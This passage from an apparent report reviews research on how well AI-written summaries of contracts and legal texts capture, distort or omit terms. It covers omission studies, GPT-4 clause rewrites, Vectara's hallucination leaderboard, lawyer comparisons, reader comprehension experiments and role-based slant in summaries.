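A longer summary includes more of the important facts only if the model uses the extra space for them. In Dou and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 wrote 712 words on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 476, yet Gemini had higher recall. GPT-4.1 devoted more of its summary to facts outside the checklist.

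*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, include in summaries of different lengths. The models summarized medical trial abstracts, parts of scientific papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the researchers checked which questions each summary answered. Even 10-word summaries of medical trials included the trial's subject, but the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. If models treat contracts the same way, a very short summary would include the price and length of the deal but leave out the conditions attached to them.

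The models' priorities were consistent across runs but only weakly matched experts' ratings of importance. When asked directly what was important, the models gave answers that did not predict what they put in their summaries. A signer therefore cannot find out what a summary has dropped by asking the model this question. None of the texts were legal documents, so the order in which current models drop contract terms is still unknown.

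### Rare terms

A term can be rare because few documents contain it, or because a document mentions it only once. Settlements in the civil rights cases were rare in both ways and usually came near the end of the record, while the parties' names recurred throughout. A contract may likewise repeat "the Customer" hundreds of times but give the deadline for stopping a renewal in one sentence.

The salience study found that summaries do not omit a topic just because few documents mention it. Only 26% of the trial abstracts discussed adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently. The poor results for settlements may therefore have more to do with how late they appear, how many separate details they involve, or the fact that they are mentioned only once. The study of 102 contracts cannot separate rarity from complexity either, since the categories with the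 weakest results were both uncommon and complex. Models may also give too much weight to the opening of a text, which would make them more likely to omit late clauses.

### Terms that depend on distant text

Some terms look unimportant until the reader knows a definition from elsewhere in the contract. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. A model given this clause without the definition gave the wrong answer about whether the duty covered a similar name outside the exhibit.

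When the researchers withheld the relevant definitions, GPT-5.6-terra answered an estimated 13.2% of 6,529 contract questions incorrectly. In a sample weighted toward hard questions, adding the definition lowered the error rate from 21.3% to 16.0%, but about half of the original errors remained. Software that searched for relevant passages found the definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The percentages are approximate because a model drafted the answers to these multiple-choice questions, and some of those answers were wrong or unsupported.

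The researchers did not test summaries, but a model that misjudges a term's scope is also likely to misjudge its importance. In the earlier payroll bureau example, the definition of "Confidential Information" determined how much the shop could recover, yet it would look like one of the most routine passages in the contract.

Splitting a contract into pieces makes such connections harder to see. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted conflicts between distant sections of four documents. In a software agreement, for example, one section capped a party's liability and another removed the cap for data breaches. Ten models reviewed each document either whole or divided among five agents, whose separate reports were then combined. For every model that could find the conflicts in a whole document, the detection rate fell by at least two-thirds when the work was divided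 among agents.

The section divisions in that experiment did not match the documents' real structure, so Fukui corrected them and repeated the test on a fund prospectus and a software specification. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 87.5% of the conflicts when it read the whole document and 15% when five agents each read a part. Reading in pieces can therefore recover isolated terms, as it did in the civil rights cases, but miss how one term affects another. The method used for those cases carried a list forward from piece to piece, which might preserve some connections between terms, but the researchers did not test this.

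### Protections the contract lacks

The sample agreement has no minimum service level and no right for the customer to retrieve its data when the agreement ends. A summary that covered all ten terms perfectly would mention neither gap. The earlier definition of an omission doesn't cover these gaps, because it applies only to terms the contract contains. But a customer who assumes that business software comes with these protections could sign a deal they would have refused had they known.

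Summarizing a document's contents doesn't require mentioning what is absent, and instructions can discourage it further. The prompt in Dou and colleagues' study told models to omit any information that the documents did not contain. Their extraction agent could mark an item "Not Applicable" only if it found evidence that the item did not apply. Failing to find the item was not enough. That rule guards against false reports of absence, but contracts rarely state that a protection is missing. A tool meant to warn signers needs a list of the protections to expect in that kind of contract, and has to search the whole document for each one.

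A warning about a missing term also needs careful wording, because the customer may have rights that the contract does not state. As *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) explains, American courts can supply a reasonable term when an agreement omits one that is essential to determining the parties' rights. "The agreement does not mention service levels" is safer than "You have no right to a working service", which is a legal conclusion that the text alone cannot support.

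## Terms that summaries change or invent

A summary can mention every material term and still mislead the signer by changing the meaning of one. In *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher (2025) looked for such changes in simplified versions of the terms of well-known companies, including Netflix, Amazon and Airbnb. They use "smart reader" to mean a tool that uses a language model to simplify contracts and privacy policies for consumers. Their chapter came out in February 2025, but the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the examples are better evidence of how a rewrite can change a contract's meaning than of how often current models do it.

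### How GPT-4 rewrote consumer clauses

The researchers chose clauses that matter to consumers and had GPT-4 simplify each one. Their prompt, developed over several rounds, asked for shorter and simpler language, no loss of information and care with legal concepts. The section-by-section notes on the study that Arbel (2024) published describe faults in at least seven of the simplified clauses. The notes are auto-generated and refer readers to the full text as the authoritative version.

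| Clause | Original | GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal: changes to the agreement | A change takes effect only if the company communicates it | Could suggest that the company can make changes entirely on its own |
| Wall Street Journal: arbitration | Most disputes go to arbitration, but customers can still complain to state or federal agencies | No mention of agencies, less emphasis on arbitration, and changed meanings for "intellectual property" and "equitable relief" |
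| Airbnb: data from third parties | Covers friend lists, background checks and information from insurers | No mention of friend lists, and misleading about consent to background checks |
| Netflix: refunds | No refunds, but only "to the extent permitted by the applicable law" | Netflix cannot refund payments |
| Amazon: reviews and comments | Users guarantee that their content is accurate and harmless, and cover Amazon's losses from claims about it | Most duties present, but in a casual tone and without some restrictions |
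| Amazon: delivery | Ownership and the risk of loss both pass to the buyer once the carrier has the goods | The goods belong to the buyer from that point, but it is unclear who bears a loss |
| Spotify: liability | Excludes several types of damages and caps the rest at 12 months' payments or $30, whichever is greater | Inexact phrases in place of specific legal terms |

A small change in GPT-4's summary of Amazon's delivery clause left out the risk of loss. Under Amazon's wording, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a database of online platforms' terms, "the risk of loss and title for such items pass to you" when the carrier receives them. GPT-4 wrote that "they are yours once we give them to the carrier for delivery." A lawyer might infer the risk from the ownership, but most buyers would probably find the sentence reassuring. If the carrier loses a $900 laptop, the buyer bears the loss under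 the original clause alone.

The Netflix and Wall Street Journal errors instead make the customer's position look worse than it is. Some places require refunds in certain circumstances, and a subscriber there who trusts the summary may never ask for one. A newspaper customer may think arbitration is the only way to complain. Neither error is likely to stop anyone from signing up, so the harm would come when the customer has a problem.

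Some rewrites succeeded. GPT-4 captured the logic of Yahoo's clause on sharing users' information, and it made the Wall Street Journal's power to change its terms much clearer despite the fault in the table. In a separate test on Spotify's full terms, ChatGPT and Claude each found most of the 11 "traps" for unwary consumers that the researchers had identified, but they missed different ones.

The study doesn't support an estimate of the error rate, because the researchers chose the clauses partly for their difficulty and judged the results themselves. GPT-4 also rewrote only one clause at a time, which is easier than summarizing a whole contract. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, but how often they make these errors in contracts still seems to be unknown.

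### Shorter and easier to read

Versions of the study's abstract give different figures for how much shorter the contracts became. The June 2023 draft, *How Smart are Smart Readers?* (Arbel and Becher, 2023), gives a reduction of 66.9% and a saving of 14 minutes and 41 seconds in reading time. Another version, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, gives 49%. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2025), gives no figure. The figures in Arbel's notes are close to those in the June draft. Simplified contracts were about 30% of the original length, and average reading time fell from 20 minutes and 45 seconds to 6 minutes and 6 seconds.

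The June draft also describes a change from college-level text to a fifth-grade reading level. Arbel reports this result for the best model, an early version of Claude, which lowered the reading level by 5.6 grades, to grade 5.4. The average improvement across models was only 1.47 grades, and some models made the contracts harder to read. The average count of difficult words fell by 61%. GPT-4 made larger gains on single clauses. It roughly halved the education needed to read them and brought the arbitration clause from doctoral level to eighth grade.

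These grades come from formulas that measure the surface of a text. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of those in the study, is:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Consider three invented versions of a refund clause like Netflix's:

| Version | Words | Syllables | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the extent permitted by the applicable law, payments are nonrefundable. | 11 | 22 | 12.3 |
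| We cannot refund payments. | 4 | 7 | 6.6 |
| We cannot refund payments unless the law says we must. | 10 | 14 | 4.8 |

The second version is wrong wherever the law requires a refund, but it scores almost six grades better than the first. The third keeps the exception and scores best, because its extra words are short. Dropping the exception shortens the clause but doesn't make it more readable by this measure. A vendor's claim that its summaries read at an eighth-grade level is therefore not evidence that they are faithful.

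### Why plain language changes the meaning

The simplified version of Netflix's clause dropped a qualifier, a phrase that limits how far a statement applies. "To the extent permitted by the applicable law" and its variants appear in so many contracts that they look like padding, and readers learn nothing definite from them without knowing which law applies and what it requires. A model producing brief, concrete text will tend to cut such phrases. The simplified clause was only 16% shorter than the original, so a strict length limit did not cause the omission. GPT-4's version of the Wall Street Journal clause obscured another qualifier, the condition that the newspaper must communicate its changes.

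The right to complain to an agency works as an exception to the arbitration rule. Plain-language writing usually puts one idea in each sentence, which separates a rule from its exceptions. For terms 7 and 8 of the sample agreement, a plain version might read, "The supplier owes you at most a year's fees. This limit does not apply if it breaches confidentiality." If a model then drops the second sentence to save space, the reader can't tell from the first that anything is missing. The contract itself might include "subject to clause 14" within the rule, so its reader would at least know there is an exception.

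Legal terms cause a different problem, because courts have given them meanings that everyday words don't share. "Equitable relief" mainly covers court orders to do something or stop doing it, rather than to pay money. "Fair compensation" sounds like a plain equivalent but describes almost the opposite remedy. One of the simplified clauses in Arbel and Becher's study confused "consequential" damages with "follow-on" damages. In American contract law, consequential damages are usually losses that depend on the injured party's own circumstances, such as the profit from a sale that fell through when a service failed. A reader could take "follow-on" to mean every later loss, including the cost of a replacement service, which often counts as a direct loss.

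The accurate alternative is to keep the legal term and explain it, but this takes more words and may lower the readability score. A longer version can also be inaccurate. The simplified Spotify disclaimer, for example, was slightly longer than the original but had a different legal meaning.

A rewrite can also soften an obligation. Contracts use formal verbs such as "warrant" and "indemnify", which plain language avoids. Someone who warrants that a review is accurate accepts liability if it isn't, and someone who indemnifies Amazon agrees to cover its losses from claims about the review. "Make sure your review is accurate" describes the same behavior but sounds like advice, without indicating that ignoring it could cost money. The rewritten delivery clause also softened a burden by stating the benefit, ownership, and leaving the buyer to infer the risk. In the sample agreement, "let the supplier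 know 90 days ahead if you don't want to renew" would make a strict deadline sound like a courtesy.

Sometimes the source text is unclear. Spotify's terms first make uninstalling the service the user's only remedy and then cap the money a user can recover, which implies a second remedy. A summary that reads smoothly probably includes only one of these positions, so the reader will not know that the contract contained both. A more faithful summary would report both statements and note that they conflict, although it would be less tidy.

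### Inventing terms with the contract at hand

One of the simplified clauses suggested a requirement for the user's active consent that did not exist in the original, even though the model was given that text. Arbel counts this added protection among the study's substantial problems.

That differs from the best-known legal hallucinations, in which lawyers have submitted court filings citing cases that ChatGPT invented. A model asked when a court decided a case has only the question as input, so the date has to come from its training. *Hallucination-Free?* calls this a closed-book setting. Legal research tools are open-book because they search a database and add the passages they find to the input. Summarizing a contract is also open-book, and it needs no search if the whole contract fits in the input.

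Summarizing a contract doesn't require a search, which removes one major cause of invention, but the model's training can still influence the summary. *Hallucination-Free?* warns that a model may follow a general rule from its training over a special rule in the passages it retrieves, because it learned the general rule from far more text. A model could likewise replace an unusual contract term with a more familiar one, as in the earlier example where 90 days' notice became 30.

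In that study, Magesh and colleagues asked three legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters 202 questions. Both companies had advertised that their methods largely prevented hallucination, but the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's tool was accurate on 65%, and one of the Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, on 42%. The researchers registered their questions in advance and reviewed the answers by hand, which makes the results convincing for legal research. However, they did not test summaries of a supplied text.

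One reason is that the tools had to find the right documents, and many of the errors may have started in that search. Another is that Magesh and colleagues explicitly chose to measure errors about the law rather than departures from the input. In one example, LexisNexis's tool relied on a real case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. The answer could have been a faithful summary of the case it cited, but it counted as a hallucination because it was wrong about current law. By contrast, a contract summary that correctly reports an unenforceable clause is faithful, although a warning about the clause would help.

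The choice of questions also matters. Seventy of them concerned differences between jurisdictions or points of law that had changed over time, where an outdated source can mislead a tool. Another 22 were included because they assumed something false about the law, and models tend to accept a user's premise. This risk does carry over to the question boxes on signing screens. A signer might ask, "How do I get my setup fee back if I cancel?" If the contract never mentions refunding the fee, a model that accepts the premise may invent a refund procedure.

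### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells AI search and hallucination-detection software, has ranked models by how often they add unsupported statements to summaries. In late 2025 it introduced a harder test because the best models' scores on the old one had become too close together. The new test has more than 7,700 texts, up from 1,000, in ten categories including law, finance and medicine. The texts are up to about 32,000 tokens long, and roughly half are complex.

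Each model receives a text with instructions to summarize it using only the information given, without inferring anything, in at most 20% of the original length. It may decline if it cannot summarize the text. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

Hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / summaries produced

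Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Much more capable models had higher rates, with 13.6% for Gemini-3-pro, then newly released, and over 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the pattern is more informative than the individual scores.

Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a similar pattern on the company's old test, with hallucination rates of 14.3% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, and 3.9% for DeepSeek V3, which does not. Reasoning models often had higher rates than comparable models without reasoning, possibly because they are more inclined to connect facts and draw conclusions, which the instructions for the new test forbid.

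Inferring facts that the contract does not state can be useful in a summary. A signer would benefit from learning that the sample agreement costs $96,000 over its 24 months, but a strict checker might mark that total as unsupported because the contract does not state it. Other inferences are dangerous, such as concluding that the agreement ends after 24 months because that is the length of its term. A single rate of unsupported statements cannot distinguish useful inferences from harmful ones, or from true additions that come from outside the text.

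The length of the summaries may also matter. If each statement has a probability p of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the probability that a summary of n statements contains at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, a summary of five statements has a 4.9% chance of containing an error, and one of 15 statements has a 14.0% chance. The rates of two models with the same p could therefore differ almost as much as those of the best and worst models named above, because one writes longer summaries. Vectara tracks average summary length for context but doesn't adjust the rate for it. Like many faithfulness scores, the rate also doesn't count omissions.

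Vectara runs this test and scores it with its own model. It sells both the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so high rates for leading models are good for its business. Its researchers have acknowledged the weaknesses of such detectors. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain that they developed FaithJudge because existing detection methods are limited. FaithJudge grades summaries using hallucinations that people have labeled. Vectara's new test nevertheless relies on HHEM.

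The results probably understate how difficult contracts are to summarize. Hallucination rates were consistently higher for complex texts and generally higher for longer ones, and contracts are often both. One of Vectara's examples of a complex text is from an electronic device's manual and repeatedly refers to tables elsewhere, much as a contract clause depends on other clauses. But Vectara does not say whether its legal texts include any contracts, and it keeps the texts private. Its definition of hallucination covers more than invention, so a good detector should also flag distorted terms.

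### Arabic news and Saudi privacy policies

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) tested AI summaries of Arabic news stories and Saudi privacy policies. The privacy policies are closer to contracts because they set out terms that users usually accept without negotiating. Six models summarized 100 texts. Five models, all of which had also written summaries, then judged each summary as accurate, inaccurate or not a summary. Four of the five judges were among the strongest or most specialized models available to the researchers for Arabic.

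On average, the judges found 7.20% of the summaries unfaithful, compared with 5.04% under a 50-word limit. Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that a length limit reduces unfaithfulness by about 30% without retraining, which would make it an easy improvement for a contract tool.

Their tables give much weaker support for this conclusion than the averages suggest. One model, Jais-70B, did not write summaries under the limit, so a fair comparison has to use the other five. Their average fell from 7.28% to 5.04%, but the change depends entirely on one judge:

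| Judge | No length limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Jais-70B | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Average | 7.28% | 5.04% |

The small changes in the other four judges' verdicts cancel out. The researchers report that the overall difference is statistically significant, but their calculation treats the verdicts as independent, even though five judges assessed each summary. The short summaries may have been better, or Llama may only have been biased against long ones. The experiment had no human verdicts to settle the question. Even a real reduction in changed or invented terms would probably come with more omissions.

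The choice of judge also affects which model looks unfaithful. With no length limit, GPT-4o rejected none of its own summaries, but Jais-70B rejected 30% of them. The paper's discussion gives Jais-70B the highest unfaithfulness rate of any model, 15.67%, but according to the tables, that is the share of all summaries that Jais-70B rejected as a judge. The judges found 6.8% of the summaries Jais-70B wrote unfaithful, a lower rate than for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5.

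Alotaibi and colleagues combined results for privacy policies and news stories, so the study gives no separate rate for documents that resemble contracts. For anyone choosing a summarizing tool, its clearest lesson is that the rate depends heavily on which model judges the summaries. For the same unrestricted summaries from all six models, the rate ranged from 1.17% with GPT-4o as judge to 15.67% with Jais-70B, so a vendor could advertise either figure.

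## AI summaries compared with lawyers' summaries and with reading the contract

The importance of these errors and omissions depends on what signers would have done without an AI summary. Some would have paid a lawyer, but most would have skimmed the contract or signed it unread. Lawyers also leave things out, and people who read a contract often misunderstand it.

### Lawyers' summaries in the Vals report

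In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published a comparison of four vendors' legal AI tools with human lawyers. Every tool scored higher than the lawyers at summarizing documents, according to the legal technology blog LawSites. Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel scored highest, with 77.2% (margin of error 3 points) against the lawyers' 50.3% (3.6 points), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The average for all competitors was 64.2%, so most of the tools had a smaller lead over the lawyers.

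A group of law firms supplied more than 500 samples of real work across seven types of task. Lawyers from Cognia, a legal services company, received the tasks as ordinary client requests, unaware that they were part of a test, and worked without generative AI. Vals's software then compared each response, with its source hidden, with a reference answer, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*. An announcement carried by LegalTechTalk before the study listed the scoring criteria as accuracy, usefulness, citations, style and format.

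This method favors long answers. Vals AI suggests in its report on a later study, *VLAIR*, that lawyers lost points in both studies because they write shorter, more direct answers, which may not include every element of the model answer. Suppose the model answer for the sample agreement listed all ten terms. A lawyer who wrote three careful sentences about the notice deadline, price rises and the liability cap might score 30%, while a tool that listed seven terms without comment might score 70%. A client who had already agreed the other terms might prefer the lawyer's summary. But someone who knows nothing about the contract needs the missing terms, so it is reasonable to reward completeness for that reader.

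Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from everything except legal research after Vals had written the report, telling Artificial Lawyer that a major product upgrade had made the results out of date. The claim that every tool beat the lawyers therefore covers only tools whose vendors allowed publication. But withdrawals cannot explain CoCounsel's lead over the lawyers, because removing another tool changes neither CoCounsel's score nor the lawyers'.

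There seems to have been no later round on summarization. The next round, in October 2025, tested legal research with about 200 questions. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymized answers, so the AI products' lead did not depend on an automated grader. That lead was also much smaller than in the summarization round. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

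The summarization result doesn't necessarily conflict with the civil rights cases discussed earlier, because the two comparisons used different reference texts. In the civil rights cases, models left out much of what the experts reported, but the experts' summaries defined the correct answer, so no model could have outscored them. Vals compared the AI and lawyers' summaries with a third text, and the lawyers' summaries were incomplete too. The civil rights experts also spent more hours on each summary than most clients would pay for.

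The tasks came from large law firms and the tools were professional products, so the scores do not apply directly to a summary of a lease on a signing screen. The tools are also nearly two years old, and models have improved greatly since then, so lawyers working without AI are unlikely to have caught up on this kind of test.

### What people learn from reading the text

Few people would hire a lawyer to summarize a phone contract, so it is more relevant to compare AI summaries with reading the contract. In *Read But Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) tested how much reading helps by surveying 2,440 US homeowners who had taken part in choosing or renewing a home insurance policy. A control group of 974 used their general knowledge to judge whether a typical policy would cover certain losses. The other 1,466 judged the same losses with the relevant wording from the most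 common standard policy next to each one.

Participants rated on five-point scales how likely the policy was to cover the loss and how confident they were. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was "definitely" or "probably" on the correct side. The percentages below are their estimates, adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Loss | Does the policy cover it? | Accurate without text | Accurate with text | Confident without text | Confident with text |
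|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages the house | No | 39% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Earthquake starts a fire | Yes | 62% | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| Customer of a home business falls | No | 48% | 64% | 36% | 46% |
| Friend falls at a social gathering | Yes | 52% | 66% | 39% | 46% |
| Deck collapses from hidden termites | No | 39% | 20% | 32% | 57% |
| Deck collapses from termites the owner knew about | No | 59% | 60% | 38% | 60% |
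| Faulty switch starts a fire | Yes | 53% | 21% | 40% | 41% |

Seeing the policy wording improved accuracy in three cases, reduced it in three and made no real difference in one. Confidence rose in every case except the faulty switch. On a simple average of the seven cases, accuracy was 50% without the text and 48% with it, while confidence rose from 40% to 52%. These averages depend on which cases the researchers chose. Someone picking one of the five answers at random would be accurate 40% of the time, and people who had the policy did worse than that in three cases.

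The two earthquake cases used the same policy excerpt, which helps to explain the results. The excerpt insures the house against physical loss, then excludes losses from earthquakes, and in its last line restores coverage for a fire that an earthquake causes. Someone who stops reading at the exclusion will correctly conclude that the earthquake damage isn't covered, but will wrongly conclude the same about the fire. Schwarcz and colleagues call this a partial-reading or partial-understanding problem, though they describe the explanation as speculative. In the faulty-switch case, the policy excludes "neglect" but defines it as failing to protect property at and after the time of a loss. Many readers probably applied the word's everyday meaning to a homeowner who had seen the switch spark and only stopped using it.

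Hurried readers therefore make the same kind of mistake as a summary that drops a carve-out or ignores a definition, and experts can make it too. The researchers, who include insurance law specialists, originally thought the policy covered the deck with hidden termites. They changed their answer after advanced AI models identified a later condition they had missed. This is only one clause, but it shows that a model can sometimes interpret a contract more accurately than a specialist. It also makes that row of the table weaker evidence against ordinary readers, since many may have given the experts' original answer.

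These results may not hold for other contracts. Insurance policies often grant coverage, exclude part of it, and then make exceptions to the exclusion, while many other agreements have a simpler structure. Terms 7 and 8 of the sample agreement follow a similar pattern, but the price and the notice period do not. The control group could also rely on common beliefs about home insurance, such as that it covers fires. Someone signing an unfamiliar software contract has fewer such beliefs to rely on and would probably learn more from reading it.

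However, the experiment made reading unusually easy. Participants saw 756 words, already selected for relevance, whereas a signer has to find the important passages. Schwarcz and colleagues cite an experiment by Roseanna Sommers in which people received a 28-page bank agreement that they could read as they normally would. Fewer than 5% recalled that it mentioned arbitration, and fewer than 1% fully understood what the arbitration clause meant for them. If summaries mentioned arbitration only half the time, and one in eight people who read those summaries remembered it, about 6% of all readers would recall it, which is still more than in Sommers's experiment.

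### Measured understanding with AI help

It is less clear whether readers remember more with AI help. *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2026) describes a reading tool that uses GPT-4o to divide a company's terms of service into short passages and summarize each in at most 12 words. Colors show whether a passage favors the company or the user and how relevant it is to that user. Clicking a summary takes the reader to the original passage.

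Twenty people read the terms of Reddit and Poshmark, an online marketplace, using TermSight for one and a plain document viewer with a table of contents for the other. They had ten minutes for each and then answered six multiple-choice questions. On average they got 2.00 right with TermSight and 2.15 without it. They also wrote down what they remembered, averaging 1.54 correct facts with the tool and 1.30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit, and for recall the plausible effects ranged from a small loss to a large gain.

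The amount of text is a more likely reason than inaccurate summaries. TermSight marked 172 of the 759 passages in the social media terms as relevant to the reader. At 12 words each, the summaries of those passages could total 2,064 words, which would take almost nine minutes to read at 240 words a minute and leave about a minute for the contract itself. Inaccuracy is probably not the reason. When Huang and colleagues checked samples of the tool's output, they found five faulty color classifications among 116 passages and one false claim among 113 invented scenarios, which the tool uses to illustrate difficult phrases.

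The questions may also have disadvantaged TermSight, because the researchers designed them so that a full answer required the original text. The test therefore shows more about whether the tool helped people read the contract than about how much they could learn from the summaries alone.

Earlier research on simplified legal language had mixed results. In a 1994 experiment by Michael Masson and Mary Anne Waldron, which Schwarcz and colleagues describe, people without legal training answered about half of the questions correctly when they read original contract excerpts, and did better with simplified versions. But in several studies of privacy policies, simpler language did not improve comprehension.

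*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for court opinions. In its survey experiment, simplified AI summaries helped people understand the key features of a ruling. But the outcome of a case is easier to convey briefly than a contract's obligations, whose exceptions may matter years later.

### Reported ease and confidence

The 20 participants' test scores did not improve with TermSight, but they rated it higher on all seven questions about their reading experience, including how well they thought they had understood the terms and how confident they were of getting the relevant information. The combined effect size was about 2.7 (0.8 is usually considered large), and 19 of the 20 preferred TermSight. Participants were also more willing to read terms of service with it. If that willingness lasted outside a paid experiment, the tool could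 help people who would otherwise read nothing, a benefit the comprehension test could not detect.

In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) tested a privacy policy assistant with 22 people in Germany, all of whom rarely or never read privacy policies. The assistant is a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to grade a website's policy, shows the result as a smiley face and answers questions in a chat. Participants agreed that the simpler language had improved their understanding, and they gave the tool a usability score of 88.9 out of 100. These ratings are almost the only evidence on the assistant. The researchers did not test comprehension or include a comparison group, so it is unclear how much the participants actually understood.

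Freiberger and colleagues checked 368 chat answers and found problems in 60. Twelve left out relevant information, and another 13 were incomplete because the tool had captured only part of a policy, without alerting the user. Five contained hallucinations, one of which recommended a service with weaker privacy protection. People who had never opened these policies probably learned something from the other 308 answers. But the researchers warn that users may rely on the tool too much because they feel protected. The researchers plan to test comprehension in future work.

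People also overestimated their understanding of contracts long before AI summaries. In a 1970 study of tenants, about 70% thought most of their lease terms were fairly easy to understand, but only about half could answer simple questions about particular terms.

Among the homeowners who saw the policy wording, those who felt confident were accurate more often than the rest in six of the seven cases. In the faulty switch case, for example, 31% of the confident readers were accurate, compared with 14% of the others.

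### Who gains from an imperfect summary

Incomplete summaries can leave people better informed overall but too sure of what they know. Suppose 100 customers are about to sign the sample agreement. Without a summary, ten of them would look for the deadline to stop the renewal and find it. If all 100 instead rely on AI summaries, and 40% of the summaries include the deadline, forty customers know about it instead of ten. But about six of the ten careful customers are worse off, because their summaries omitted a deadline they would have found themselves. None of the 60 uninformed customers has any sign that a deadline is missing.

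These numbers are invented, and the losses depend on careful readers no longer searching the contract themselves. The TermSight study gives some reason to think that some would keep searching. Nineteen of the 20 participants clicked on summaries to see the original text, and nine read at least one policy mainly in its original wording. However, this was a paid reading exercise with a tool designed to lead them back to the contract. One participant compared the first summaries with the text, found them good and trusted the tool for the rest of the session. That is a sensible way to save time, but a few accurate summaries at the start are weak evidence that the tool will report an unusual clause correctly later.

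## Summaries that favour one side

A signer who compares a summary with the contract and finds every statement correct may still have a one-sided account. Here are two invented summaries of the sample agreement:

- "You get the software for 24 months at $4,000 a month. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of a price rise, and you may leave if the rise exceeds 5%. There is no cap on its liability for breaches of confidentiality, and it removes details that identify people before reusing your data."
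- "You are committed for 24 months at $4,000 a month, and the supplier may raise the price on 30 days' notice. The agreement renews automatically for 12 months unless you give 90 days' notice. The supplier's liability has a cap, equal to the last 12 months' fees."

Each summary correctly states six of the ten terms, for a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. The first would help the supplier close the sale, while the second might send the customer back to negotiate. Both mention price rises, but the term sounds like a protection in the first and a threat in the second.

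Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, measured this kind of slant in summaries of court decisions. Their favorability score compares how much of the helpful and the harmful material reaches the reader, from the point of view of one party:

Favorability = (favorable facts included / all favorable facts) − (unfavorable facts included / all unfavorable facts)

In the sample agreement, terms 6 and 8 count as favorable to the customer, terms 1 and 2 as neutral, and the other six as unfavorable. The first summary scores 2/2 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67, and the second scores 0/2 − 4/6 ≈ −0.67. A summary with all ten terms would score 0.

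The summary with the higher score is the more dangerous one for someone deciding whether to sign. It suits an advocate in court, who wants material that helps the client, but a signer most needs to know about the terms that could hurt.

### Summaries written for a legal role

The simplest source of slant is the instruction given to the model. Cho and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half on criminal law and half on private law. Each model wrote four summaries of every decision, 1,600 in all. In criminal cases, one summary was for a judge, one for a prosecutor, one for a defense attorney and one for a reader whose role was not stated. In private-law cases, attorneys for the opposing parties replaced the prosecutor and defense attorney.

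Summaries for advocates included fewer of the decision's facts than summaries for judges or for no stated role. Differences between the prompts explain much of this. When no role was stated, the prompt was only a request to summarize the judgment. The prompts for judges and prosecutors called for the facts and then the legal arguments. The prompts for advocates called for arguments that would help the client, facts to support those arguments, and answers to the other side's likely objections. The summaries o1 wrote for advocates were about twice as long as those it wrote for no stated role, so a lack of space doesn't explain the missing facts.

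The models were therefore largely following instructions, so the result is not evidence that they favour one side without being told to. It does show that a few lines in a prompt can change which facts a summary includes, and this matters when the reader never sees the prompt.

An early check in the study is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Another model, o3-mini, rated the bias of o1's summaries from 0 to 10, using experts' summaries from the law blog *Swissblawg* as a neutral standard. Advocates' summaries scored about half a point higher than judges' summaries. But the prompt described each summary as "tailored to support" a particular role, which encourages o3-mini to find bias. Even the judges' summaries averaged about 6.5, so the rating probably reflects omissions of any kind more than partisanship.

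The favorability scores come from a separate evaluation, in which GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model checked what each summary included. The table gives the scores for criminal cases from the defense's point of view. The ± figures show how much each score varied between versions of the automated evaluation.

| Summary written for | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Court's reasoning (GPT-4o) | Court's reasoning (DeepSeek) |
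|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated role | 0.047 ± 0.055 | 0.048 ± 0.082 | −0.044 ± 0.052 | −0.061 ± 0.049 |
| Judge | 0.026 ± 0.022 | 0.030 ± 0.034 | −0.071 ± 0.039 | −0.097 ± 0.048 |
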